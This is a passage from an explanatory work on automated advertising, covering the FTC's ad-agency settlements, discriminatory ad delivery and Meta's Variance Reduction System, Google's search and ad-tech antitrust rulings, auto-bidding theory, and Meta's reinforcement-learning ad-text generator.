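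In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued Dentsu, Publicis and WPP's media-buying arm, and all three settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing. Havas agreed to settle in June, the last of the six large groups to do so. The FTC filed both sets of settlements for a judge's approval.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) sets ten-year terms for WPP. WPP may not agree with other agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or political commentary. It also may not steer clients' money with lists based on political views, journalistic standards or judgments about what counts as misinformation. CNA's *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott* describes the settlements as a ban on exclusion lists, but WPP can still use such a list if a client expressly asks for it. It can't offer that client's list to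 another client. It must also tell the FTC how often publishers appear on the lists that clients request on political grounds.

The FTC argues that agencies should compete over brand safety as they do over price. If each had its own standard, an advertiser could choose the one that gave it the best mix of reach, cost and caution, and a publisher rejected by one agency could still sell to the others. The six groups handled 52% of American media spending in 2023, so a site loses access to about 9% of the total if one average-sized group refuses it, and to more than half if all six do. The complaint quotes an official of the agencies' trade association who said they had to "put competition aside" on safety, and an email in which GARM's leader wanted the definition of misinformation to cover the conservative site Breitbart.

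Advertisers reply that nobody has to pay for speech they dislike, and that X's customers left for their own reasons. Musk's public remarks and staff cuts make that easy to believe, and the gift-card experiment suggests that a company benefits from avoiding such placements whatever its rivals do. Common definitions also have a practical use, because a platform can't easily sort its videos into different categories for every agency.

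The FTC has stronger evidence that the agencies made an agreement than that the agreement caused harm. The quotations show agencies settling on a common floor, which competition law treats differently from a hundred companies each deciding separately to leave after reading the same newspaper. As evidence of harm, the FTC says conservative publishers' advertising sales fell sharply at about the time the misinformation category was introduced, but it does not compare them with other publishers' sales. The agencies settled, so no court has tested either claim. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cast the only vote to sue.

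Individual advertisers can still choose under these orders, but they now have to know that they have a choice. Four out of five managers in the survey did not think their company had appeared on a misinformation site, and managers who see no problem are unlikely to ask their agency for a list. The WPP order also excludes purchases made by demand-side platforms, so the companies that run this buying software can still refuse sites under their own rules.

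## Housing and job advertisements on Facebook

The software that places an advertisement also determines who sees it. If it leaves out most women or most Black people, an employer may never find out. Researchers call this imbalance skewed delivery when the advertiser's settings did not cause it. Skewed delivery spoils comparisons between two advertisements, as Facebook's A/B tests showed, and it may be illegal when the advertisements are for jobs or homes.

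### The 2019 experiments

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to see who would receive them. In one experiment, they advertised eleven kinds of job, including lumberjack, nurse and lawyer, and linked to listings on a real job site. Each job had five versions of the advertisement, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All 55 advertisements ran for the same 24 hours with the same target audience and budget, and were set to optimize for clicks.

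Facebook reports viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, they uploaded the records of about 900,000 white voters from one set of regions and about 900,000 Black voters from another. Facebook's report on viewers' locations then showed roughly how many people of each race had seen an advertisement. About a tenth of the viewers were outside these regions, so the researchers could not classify them.

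The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. An employer that advertised only one of these jobs could have looked up its audience's split by sex but not by race, and it would have had no other job to compare it with.

The researchers also advertised homes, and found little difference by sex. The white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. This 22-point gap between two housing advertisements with identical settings is the evidence of skew. An uneven split alone would not show skew, because the Black and white voters on the list may not use Facebook equally. An unrelated advertisement that linked to Google reached about the same racial mix as the luxury rentals.

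These were the researchers' own advertisements, so the percentages don't show how Facebook delivers lumber or housing advertisements in general.

### Price and predicted relevance

Price is one cause of skew in who sees an advertisement. Ali and colleagues ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience with the smallest budgets and less than 45% with the largest, probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so an advertiser with little money loses more of the auctions for them. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had suggested this explanation after an earlier experiment, in which advertisements for science and technology careers went mostly to men although women were more likely to click on them. This can happen even if nobody holds a view about women in science, for example when a cosmetics company outbids a small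 college for advertising space shown to women.

The lumber and cashier advertisements competed for the same people at the same time with the same budget, so price can't explain why their audiences differed. The other cause is Facebook's prediction of how relevant an advertisement is to each person. To isolate it, the researchers advertised a bodybuilding site and a cosmetics site. Without text or pictures, the bodybuilding audience was 48% male and the cosmetics audience was 40% male. With a matching picture, more than 75% of the bodybuilding audience were men and more than 90% of the cosmetics audience were women. The headline and text made little difference. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences switched within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

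To test whether Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself or learning from people's early reactions, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the file still contained the image. Across the United States, the audience was about 58% male for the invisible "male" pictures and about 44% male for the invisible "female" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the software had almost certainly classified the images itself.

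A small difference in predicted click rates can produce a large difference in who sees an advertisement. Suppose an employer is willing to pay $1 a click, and the software predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.9% of women will click. The software then in effect bids 1.2 cents for each man and 0.9 cents for each woman. If the best rival bid is always 1 cent, every man sees the advertisement and no woman does. Rival bids vary in practice, so the split is usually less extreme, but it can still be much wider than the difference in predicted interest.

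### Whether the skew reflects real interest

One defense of skewed delivery is that the software is doing what the advertiser asked. If men are more interested in lumber work, showing the advertisement equally to men and women gets the employer fewer clicks and shows many women something they don't want. Ali and colleagues accept that skewed delivery may be fine for entertainment. Their advertisement for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and their advertisement for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white, which may match people's tastes. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, cite research showing that if groups really respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery lowers performance even when every prediction is accurate.

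I find this convincing for albums but much less so for jobs. Interest doesn't explain the skew that comes from prices, since women in Lambrecht and Tucker's experiment were more interested than men but saw fewer of the advertisements. The auction can also exaggerate any difference in interest. A group's average interest is a poor reason to withhold a job advertisement from one of its members. A woman who would like to work in lumber may not see the advertisement because other women ignored similar ones. She has no way of knowing what she missed, whereas with a newspaper she could have turned to the jobs page.

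A related defense is that fewer women may be qualified for some jobs. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for qualifications and still found that Facebook's delivery differed by sex. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests a platform can sell job advertisements without it. But equally qualified people can want different jobs, so the audit is stronger evidence against the argument about qualifications than against the one about interest.

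Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, proposes that platforms choose which advertisements about economic opportunities to show people based on their stated preferences instead of the platforms' own estimates of relevance. For example, a woman who ticked "forestry" would see advertisements for lumber jobs.

### The housing department's charge and the 2022 settlement

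American law prohibits discrimination in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, but regulators at first concentrated on what advertisers did. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica showed that a housing advertiser on Facebook could exclude people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook settled several lawsuits in 2019 and stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or ZIP code. This did not change how Facebook's software chose who in the target audience saw an advertisement. It may have given the software more influence, because advertisers with fewer targeting options have to start with broader audiences.

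In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, partly through its ad delivery system. Facebook replied that HUD had no evidence about delivery. Ali and colleagues published the first version of their paper a few days later. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) calls their paper a starting point for the government's later lawsuit. According to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*, Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, which moved the case to the Justice Department.

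The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day, so no court decided whether skewed delivery is illegal. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for a company of its size. More importantly, the settlement required it to change its delivery software for housing advertisements. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that fixing the bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

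Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (January 2023) announced the result, called the Variance Reduction System. Meta also promised to extend it to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system for Meta, where they worked. It compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it, then changes the bids:

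1. The advertiser labels its advertisement as housing and chooses an audience, such as adults in Chicago. The eligible audience is everyone who fits that description and has seen any advertisement on Meta's services in the past 30 days.
2. Meta calculates each group's share of all the advertising shown to the eligible audience. If women saw half of it, they should see about half of the housing advertisement's impressions.
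3. Once the advertisement is running, Meta counts its impressions by group. It takes sex from people's profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. To protect privacy, it works with batches of people and adds random noise to the counts.
4. Meta then measures the gap, or "variance", which is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience.
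5. Before each later auction, a model receives the direction of the gap and a numerical summary of the person's behavior, but not the person's sex or race. It predicts whether showing the advertisement to this person would narrow the gap.
6. If so, the software multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed amount, enough to have won about 40% of comparable past auctions. If not, it can lower the bid. Separate models handle sex and race, and the bid goes up only if both agree.

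Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment is 50% white, 25% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, but those groups have received 35%, 40%, 15% and 10% of the impressions so far. The gap is 15%, because 15 of every 100 impressions would have to move from Black to white viewers. The software would then raise bids for people whose behavior suggests that showing them the advertisement would help close the gap.

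*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the outcome is the same as if the software had used sex and race directly.

In a two-week test at Meta, the system cut the share of housing advertisements with a gap above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race.

### The targets and what reviewers found

The settlement sets the percentage of housing advertisements whose actual audience must differ from the eligible audience by no more than 10%, and a lower percentage that must stay within 5%. These targets rose in stages. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, reviewed the results every four months. The table gives figures from an early review and the final targets, for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

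| Largest gap allowed | Early target | Early result | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta later met the final targets for race by a small margin. Guidehouse confirmed that 81.3% of housing advertisements were within the looser limit and 58.8% were within the stricter one. Nearly one housing advertisement in five could therefore miss the looser limit for race without Meta breaking the agreement.

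Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Guidehouse could not inspect Meta's internal data, ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs.

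They also found loopholes in the targets. The settlement counts impressions, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, whatever its size. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions, so a platform could meet the 81% target for race in larger campaigns while leaving those advertisements, and therefore most impressions, uncorrected. They don't show that Meta used either loophole.

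To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as shampoo and golf, labeling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 tests of race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Most gaps by sex were already small without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected advertisements. This may have made the corrected advertisements look closer to the target than they were, but the system clearly changed who saw them.

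With the system on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of a hair-product advertisement, both of the groups compared saw less of it, so some of the equality came from showing it to fewer people overall. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how it changed their bids or what the changes cost them.

Imana and colleagues divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than leaving the budget undivided. Meta could do the same for advertisers, since it already estimates race and divides budgets automatically.

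### Jobs, credit and the end of the settlement

The system appears to do much less where no court required it. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of the viewers were Black. When they labeled it as a job or credit advertisement, 55% to 60% were Black, close to the 60% to 65% without correction. The difference is large, though they tested only one advertisement this way, on three audiences.

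Housing may now be in the same position. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court in a letter that the settlement would end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court has extended it since, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to reviews. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but without those reports, outsiders would have to go back to running test advertisements to learn whether delivery had changed.

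The settlement also did not cover other companies or other kinds of advertising. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that was using Google Search ads to promote help for small businesses. Women owned fewer businesses than men in the state, so the agency wanted half of its audience to be female. The agency found in its figures for April to November 2024 that Google had consistently favored men.

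The agency split its budget into separate campaigns, as Imana and colleagues had done. Google can't identify everyone's sex, so campaigns aimed only at men and women would have excluded the people it labels "unknown", who may be poorer than average or non-binary. The agency therefore included them in its split. This reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only men and women, though more than ignoring sex altogether. American landlords and employers couldn't copy the method, because the rules against discriminatory targeting also stop them from setting aside part of their budgets for women.

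## Google's advertising auctions in court

In two antitrust cases against Google, the American government could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, whereas researchers had to buy test advertisements to find out how Meta's software chose its audiences. Judges found that Google had broken the law in both cases, one about search and the other about the software that sells advertising space on the open web.

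Auto-bidding gives a platform like Google a conflict of interest. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) describes markets in which the platform provides the bidding software, predicts what each advertising slot is worth to the advertiser, and writes the auction rules. The advertiser wants to pay less for each sale, but the platform sells the slots and usually earns more when prices rise.

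### How Google raised search prices

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. It had done so through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. American law doesn't forbid a monopolist to charge high prices, so Judge Mehta treated Google's ad price increases as evidence of its monopoly power, not as a separate violation.

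Jerry Dischler, a Google vice-president, agreed at trial that the company had "pricing knobs or tunings", according to the Justice Department's trial slides. One adjustment described in the 2024 ruling is called squashing. In a search auction, the winner's price per click depends on the runner-up's bid and on how likely Google thinks people are to click each ad. Suppose Google predicts that 10% of searchers will click the shoe retailer's ad and 5% will click a rival's, and the rival bids $4 a click. The rival's bid is worth 20 cents per search to Google, so the retailer has to pay $2 a click to match it. If Google uses squashing to raise the rival's predicted rate to 6%, the retailer has to pay $2.40, although neither company has changed its bid or its ad.

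Another adjustment sometimes swapped the top two advertisements at random when their scores were close. An advertiser that wanted to be sure of first place therefore had to outbid its rival by more.

Advertisers mostly did not notice the price increases. Judge Mehta returned to this finding in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided the remedies. He wrote that Google "endeavored to raise prices incrementally" so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations in the auction.

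Target-based bidding can make a price increase even harder to notice. In the earlier example, the retailer's $50 target bought thirty conversions, ten each at $20, $50 and $80. If every price rises by 10%, the software can buy only 26 conversions before the average reaches $50. The retailer's report still shows the campaign on target, and the retailer could easily blame the drop in sales on the weather or a competitor's promotion.

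Judge Mehta also found that Google had taken control and data away from advertisers without losing customers. In 2014 it stopped letting advertisers insist on exact keyword matches, which put more advertisers into each auction and raised prices. In 2020 Google cited privacy when it cut the information it gave advertisers about searches that led to few clicks. He counted both changes among the harmful effects of the exclusive contracts.

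### Google's defense in the search case

Google argued that its advertisements had improved, so a higher price per click could still be good value. This is possible. If the price of a click rises from $2 to $2.40 but the chance of a sale after a click rises from 4% to 5%, the cost of a sale falls from $50 to $48. But squashing can raise the price without improving anything for the retailer, and better advertisements wouldn't explain why Google disguised the increases as noise.

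Google also pointed to competition from other platforms, and Judge Mehta partly agreed. He found that Google had monopoly power over text advertisements on general search engines, but not over search advertising as a whole, which includes product advertisements on sites such as Amazon.

Advertisers are also free to leave Google, but this puts much less pressure on its prices than it would if they could reach the same searchers elsewhere. Google handled about nine in ten searches, so an advertiser that moved its whole search budget to Bing would no longer reach most of the people searching for its products. The judge found that advertisers divide their spending among general search engines roughly in line with each engine's share of the market.

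### What the search remedies gave advertisers

The government and the states asked for four remedies to help advertisers directly. Judge Mehta granted one of them, in a narrower form.

| Request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data on every text advertisement shown or clicked | Refused | Went beyond the 2020 cut, with little evidence that it would increase competition |
| A true exact-match option for keywords | Refused | Google had removed the option over a decade earlier, and there was little evidence of a current need |
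| Freedom to export all campaign data in real time | Refused | No connection to the violations he had found |
| Notice of changes to the search text auction | Granted for material changes | Google had raised prices without advertisers' knowledge |

The data request covered each appearance of an advertisement over the previous 18 months, even if nobody clicked on it. Google already supplied nearly all the requested measures, but only as totals for each search term and keyword. An executive at Skai, which makes software for managing search advertising, testified that more detailed data could make it easier to move spending between search engines. He did not claim that it would change the market much, and Judge Mehta concluded that the benefit to competition did not justify the burden.

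Google's expert argued against restoring exact match, testifying that auto-bidding had removed or reduced the need for it. Kinshuk Jerath, the government's marketing expert, replied that keywords determine which searches an advertisement can appear on, whereas auto-bidding determines how much to bid. Jerath's distinction is correct. Good software would bid very little on an irrelevant search, but the advertiser then has to trust the seller's prediction of what is relevant. Judge Mehta found Jerath's evidence insufficient to justify ordering a product change.

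The judge had called the loss of exact match a harm, but he refused to reverse it because an antitrust remedy has to restore competition, and a feature can be useful to advertisers without doing that. His main remedies therefore aimed to help Google's rivals. Google may no longer sign exclusive distribution contracts, must share some search data with qualified competitors, and must let them show its search results and text ads.

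The disclosure rule addresses the hidden price increases. The original proposal would have required Google to report every auction change each month, possibly thousands a year. Judge Mehta asked the plaintiffs and a technical committee to choose which changes Google must report, such as full launches or changes expected to raise a typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage. If the only test were a 2% threshold, Google could raise prices by about 21% through ten unreported increases of 1.9% each.

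The judgment lasts six years. In December 2025 the court issued a second *Memorandum Opinion* about how to word it. Google was appealing the remedies ruling in September 2026, according to Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*. The Federal Trade Commission has since accused Amazon of secretly inflating prices in its own search advertising auctions. This is still an allegation in a newly filed suit, and Amazon "strongly disagrees" with it.

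### The advertising technology case

On the open web, Google has a product at every step of the auction. Google Ads and Display & Video 360 buy ad space for advertisers. AdX is an exchange, and DFP is an ad server, the software a newspaper uses to choose an ad for each space.

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had illegal monopolies over ad servers and exchanges for open-web display advertising, and that it had unlawfully tied the two. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that she rejected a claim about the networks advertisers buy through. She also did not find Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld, the companies behind some of this software, anticompetitive on their own. The case therefore established more about how Google treated publishers and rival exchanges than about its treatment of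 advertisers.

One policy at issue, Last Look, let AdX see the best bid from rival exchanges before deciding its own. Suppose a newspaper offers a thousand impressions, the best rival bid is $4, and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $6. With Last Look, AdX can win at $4.01. If it had to bid without knowing the rival's price, it might bid $5. The advertiser would then pay 99 cents more, and the newspaper would earn that much more before fees. The rival exchange is also at a disadvantage under Last Look, because its $4 bid wins only if nobody on AdX will pay more.

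Project Poirot, which began in 2017, shows the conflict from the buyer's side. PPC Land's *court rules google monopolized digital ad tech markets* describes it as adjusting bids to benefit AdX over rival exchanges. Display & Video 360 lowered its advertisers' bids on exchanges that did not run a plain second-price auction. If the shoe retailer values a thousand impressions at $10, the software might bid $7 on a rival exchange that charges winners their full bid. The retailer wins and saves $3 if the next bid is $6, but if the next bid is $8, it loses impressions it could have bought at a profit, and its money may go to AdX, where Google charges publishers a 20% fee.

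Bidding software with no connection to AdX would also lower its bids in a first-price auction, so a lower bid alone doesn't show whose interests the software served. An auditor would have to compare Google's reductions with the ones that would have been best for the advertiser.

### Rules in Virginia, a possible sale in Brussels

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX. Judge Brinkema refused to order the sale on September 2, 2026, and unsealed her opinion two weeks later. She wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a sale, as quoted in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. She applied a legal test that required a strong causal link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly, and found that lawful advantages, such as demand from Google's own advertisers, had also contributed to the monopoly.

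For indirect sales, her remedies ban Last Look and First Look, another policy that favored AdX. They also ban the Unified Pricing Rules, which since 2019 had stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. The government's expert estimated that ending these rules would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, so publishers would keep about $3.40 more of every $100 spent there. Google must also let other companies' ad servers receive AdX's bids on the same terms as its own ad server.

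For each advertisement served, Google must give publishers a file that shows the candidate prices, any adjustments, and why the winner won. Judge Mehta had refused search advertisers a different kind of record for each advertisement, partly because of the volume. The publishers' file would make a scheme like Last Look easier to detect, but would not necessarily show whether Google's buying software had chosen the best bid for its client. A monitor will have access to Google's source code, which could help answer that question.

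The order will last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reported that Google planned to appeal the 2025 liability ruling and that the Justice Department was considering its options. Google got much of what it had asked for. It had argued in its post-trial brief (Google, 2025) that its proposed changes in conduct already went further than the court's findings required. Karina Montoya argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) that the two American rulings together do very little to weaken Google's monopolies.

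The European Commission had taken a tougher position in September 2025, when it fined Google €2.95 billion. It found that Google's ad server gave AdX the value of the best rival bid in advance, and that Google's buying tools favored AdX when placing bids. The second finding directly concerns Google's conduct as the advertiser's agent. The Commission's preliminary view was that only a sale of part of the business would end the conflict of interest, but it gave Google a chance to propose another remedy. Google said it would appeal, and in November it proposed changes that did not include a sale. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, contrasts the Commission's position with the American ruling on the same conduct.

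### Why a distrustful advertiser might prefer a target

An advertiser that tells a seller its highest price takes a risk, because the seller can raise its reserve price, the minimum it will accept. Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, study this risk in theory. Both authors work at Google, and the first is Aranyak Mehta, not the judge. Their model has four stages:

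1. The seller announces a second-price auction and a reserve price.
2. The advertiser enters either a direct bid, its highest price for any one conversion, or a target for its average cost.
3. The seller sees that number and may change the reserve.
4. The auction runs.

The seller "lacks commitment" if nothing prevents it from changing the reserve at the third stage. Suppose the shoe retailer is the only bidder and earns $60 from a conversion before advertising costs. The prices of the available conversions are spread evenly from zero upward, with about one conversion for each dollar. The results below are rounded.

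| Retailer enters | Seller's reserve | Conversions | Average cost | Seller's revenue | Retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid of $60 | Zero | 60 | $30 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Bid of $60 | $60 | 60 | $60 | $3,600 | Zero |
| Bid of $30 | $30 | 30 | $30 | $900 | $900 |
| Target of $30 | Zero | 60 | $30 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Target of $30 | $24 | 48 | $30 | $1,440 | $1,440 |

If the retailer enters its true value as a direct bid, the seller raises the reserve to $60 and takes all the profit. A retailer that expects this will shade its bid to $30, because the auction has in effect become first-price.

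The seller's best reserve is zero when the retailer uses a target. The retailer pays an average of $30 regardless of the reserve, so the seller earns more only by selling more conversions. A reserve of $24 makes the cheapest conversions more expensive, so the retailer can buy fewer of the others without exceeding its target. Mehta and Perlroth prove that an advertiser facing an untrustworthy seller does better with a target than with a direct bid, even when it has competitors. In the one-bidder model, the seller usually benefits too, though they construct a case where it would earn more from direct bids.

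A target protects the retailer from a later change in the reserve, but the retailer still can't safely tell the seller what a sale is worth. With a target of $60, the retailer would make no profit.

The model also leaves out budgets, and a tight budget can remove the protection. If the retailer has only $900 to spend, it gets about 42 conversions with a reserve of zero. With a reserve of $30, it gets only 30 but still meets its target exactly. The seller earns $900 either way, but with the higher reserve it has about 12 conversions' worth of advertising space left to sell to someone else.

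Mehta and Perlroth don't claim that Google changes reserves in this way. They note that repeated dealings, experiments and outside audits can make a seller's promises credible. The auction disclosures in the search case and the monitor in the advertising technology case could serve that purpose. If the retailer could trust the seller to keep the reserve at zero, it could bid $60 directly and earn the same $1,800 as with the right target, without having to work out that target.

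### Whether to state the true target

Other researchers assume that an advertiser wants as many conversions as possible and has a firm limit on their average cost. They ask whether the advertiser should tell the software its true limit. Bidding truthfully is the best strategy in a single second-price auction, but a target applies to thousands of auctions, and rivals' software responds to it.

Li and Tang show that an advertiser can sometimes gain by entering a stricter target than it needs. When a retailer lowers its target and bids less, a rival may pay less for impressions it was already winning and use the savings to outbid a third advertiser elsewhere. The third advertiser may then have to give up impressions the retailer wanted, and the retailer could end up with more conversions.

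Alimohammadi and colleagues count an auction as truthful only if an advertiser's worst stable outcome after a truthful report is at least as good as its best outcome after any false one. They showed that neither first-price nor second-price auctions pass this test. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, by two Google researchers, replaces it with two easier tests. One compares the worst outcomes after truthful and false reports, and the other compares the best outcomes.

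Suppose the retailer's true limit is $50, and the bids could settle in either of two ways:

| Target entered | Conversions in the worse outcome | Conversions in the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $50, the true limit | 10 | 30 |
| $45 | 8 | 25 |

Stating the limit honestly passes both easier tests, because 10 is more than 8 and 30 is more than 25. It fails the demanding test, because 10 is less than 25. If the market is stuck in the worse outcome and a lower target happens to move it to the better one, the retailer gains 15 conversions by understating its limit.

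The Google researchers prove that second-price auctions pass both easier tests if the software can choose each bid separately. If the software must instead bid uniformly, multiplying all of an advertiser's valuations by the same number as in the usual formula, their proof covers only auctions with two advertisers. Li and Tang find that first-price auctions largely avoid the problems they identify when the platform requires uniform bidding. Under the stricter test, however, advertisers can still gain by misreporting in a first-price auction when they also have budgets.

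A retailer would struggle to exploit these results. It doesn't know its rivals' targets, and Li and Tang prove that even approximating a stable set of bids can be computationally hard. It could try a lower target for a few weeks and count its sales, but the platform would have far more information about why sales rose or fell.

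## Advertisements written and drawn by the platform

The court cases against Google dealt with the price and placement of advertisements that companies had mostly made themselves. Platforms now offer to make the advertisement too, which is the fourth level of delegation. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to automate the whole job by the end of 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026*, which relayed the plan, a business would supply a picture of its product and a budget. Meta's software would produce the image, video and text, choose the audience and suggest how to spend the money.

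### How much of the plan exists

When the Journal's report came out, Meta's tools made variations of existing advertisements but could not yet create campaigns from scratch, according to Verdict. In June 2026 Meta gave selected advertisers a tool that identifies which of their advertisements are working, generates new ones and tests them. The tool uses the brand's earlier advertisements and posts as examples of its style, according to Social Media Today's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*.

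Meta introduced more tools in October. Marketers can use Ads Creative Studio to make several versions of one video by changing its length, sound, captions or ending, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* that Meta was still testing features for importing material and analyzing creative. On the third-quarter earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was "rolling out" end-to-end creative tools, as quoted in TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*.

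By November 2026 Meta had much of the technology, but the newest tools worked from advertisements that a business already had. A new shop with no earlier advertisements would therefore have the least material for these tools, although it would gain most from the 2025 plan. Media buyers interviewed in April for Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) thought full automation would come much later than the end of the year. One of them, Jeremy Schulkin of the agency Hawke Media, complained that individual advertisements were set up poorly and expected brands to need people "for quite some time".

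Meta's competitors have similar tools. Google's Asset Studio generates images and videos inside Google Ads, while Performance Max and AI Max can write text for campaigns that are already running. TikTok's Symphony makes videos from a picture or a product page, and a digital avatar can present the product. Amazon can turn a product photo into a short video, and in September 2025 it added a chat tool that researches a product, proposes ideas and produces the advertisement. Amazon may find this easiest, since the seller has already given it a title, a price, photos and a description.

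### How results feed back into new advertisements

For the shoe retailer, the process has five steps:

1. The retailer supplies a photo of its boots and a line of text. A model generates versions with other headlines, backgrounds or formats.
2. The retailer approves some of the versions, or leaves on a setting that lets Meta apply changes itself.
3. When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software estimates how likely that person is to respond to each version and picks one to enter in the auction.
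4. Meta counts the clicks on each version, along with any purchases that the retailer's site reports.
5. The software shows the weak versions less often, and the next batch imitates the strong ones. Meta can also retrain the model on many advertisers' results, which changes what it writes for all of them.

Meta's newer matching software, Andromeda, has made the third step more important. Agencies told Marketing Brew it rewards advertisers for uploading many different advertisements and aiming them at a broad audience. Aaron Edwards, who runs the agency The Charles Group, said one client asked for 300 pieces of creative, and the job grew to 1,000 once his team planned for four types of customer. He also said a few distinct ideas work better than many small variations, which are what a generator produces most easily.

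The fourth step is much easier with clicks than with sales. Suppose 3.1% of people click on one text and 3.3% click on another. The retailer needs about 120,000 impressions of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 4% of clicks lead to a purchase, detecting the same relative difference in purchases takes about 3.1 million impressions of each. A small shop will never buy that many, so a system that has to learn quickly will usually learn from clicks.

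### Meta's experiment with click data

Meta has published one large test of this kind of learning. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Text Generation, a tool Meta released in November 2023. An advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookstore, and a language model suggests variations. The advertiser can edit, ignore or select them, and each advertisement can have up to five texts in total.

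The first version of the model learned to imitate sample rewrites of advertisements, which followed instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". A later version also learned from samples written by contractors. Neither version's training data included information about which texts worked.

To supply it, the researchers used old advertisements for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture, title and targeting. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to score texts in line with those results. Finally, the text generator wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and the researchers adjusted the generator to raise this quantity:

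score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the generator's writing has moved from a reference model's, and β and α set the strength of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write overly long texts. The resulting model is called AdLlama.

As in Facebook's A/B tests, Meta's software may have shown one text to people who click more often. The reward model would then have been trained to treat the extra clicks as an effect of the wording.

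The experiment ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. Meta randomly gave each one either AdLlama or the improved imitation model, and they created about 640,000 variations. Jiang and colleagues compared click rates on Facebook's mobile feed for advertisements that sought an immediate response, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

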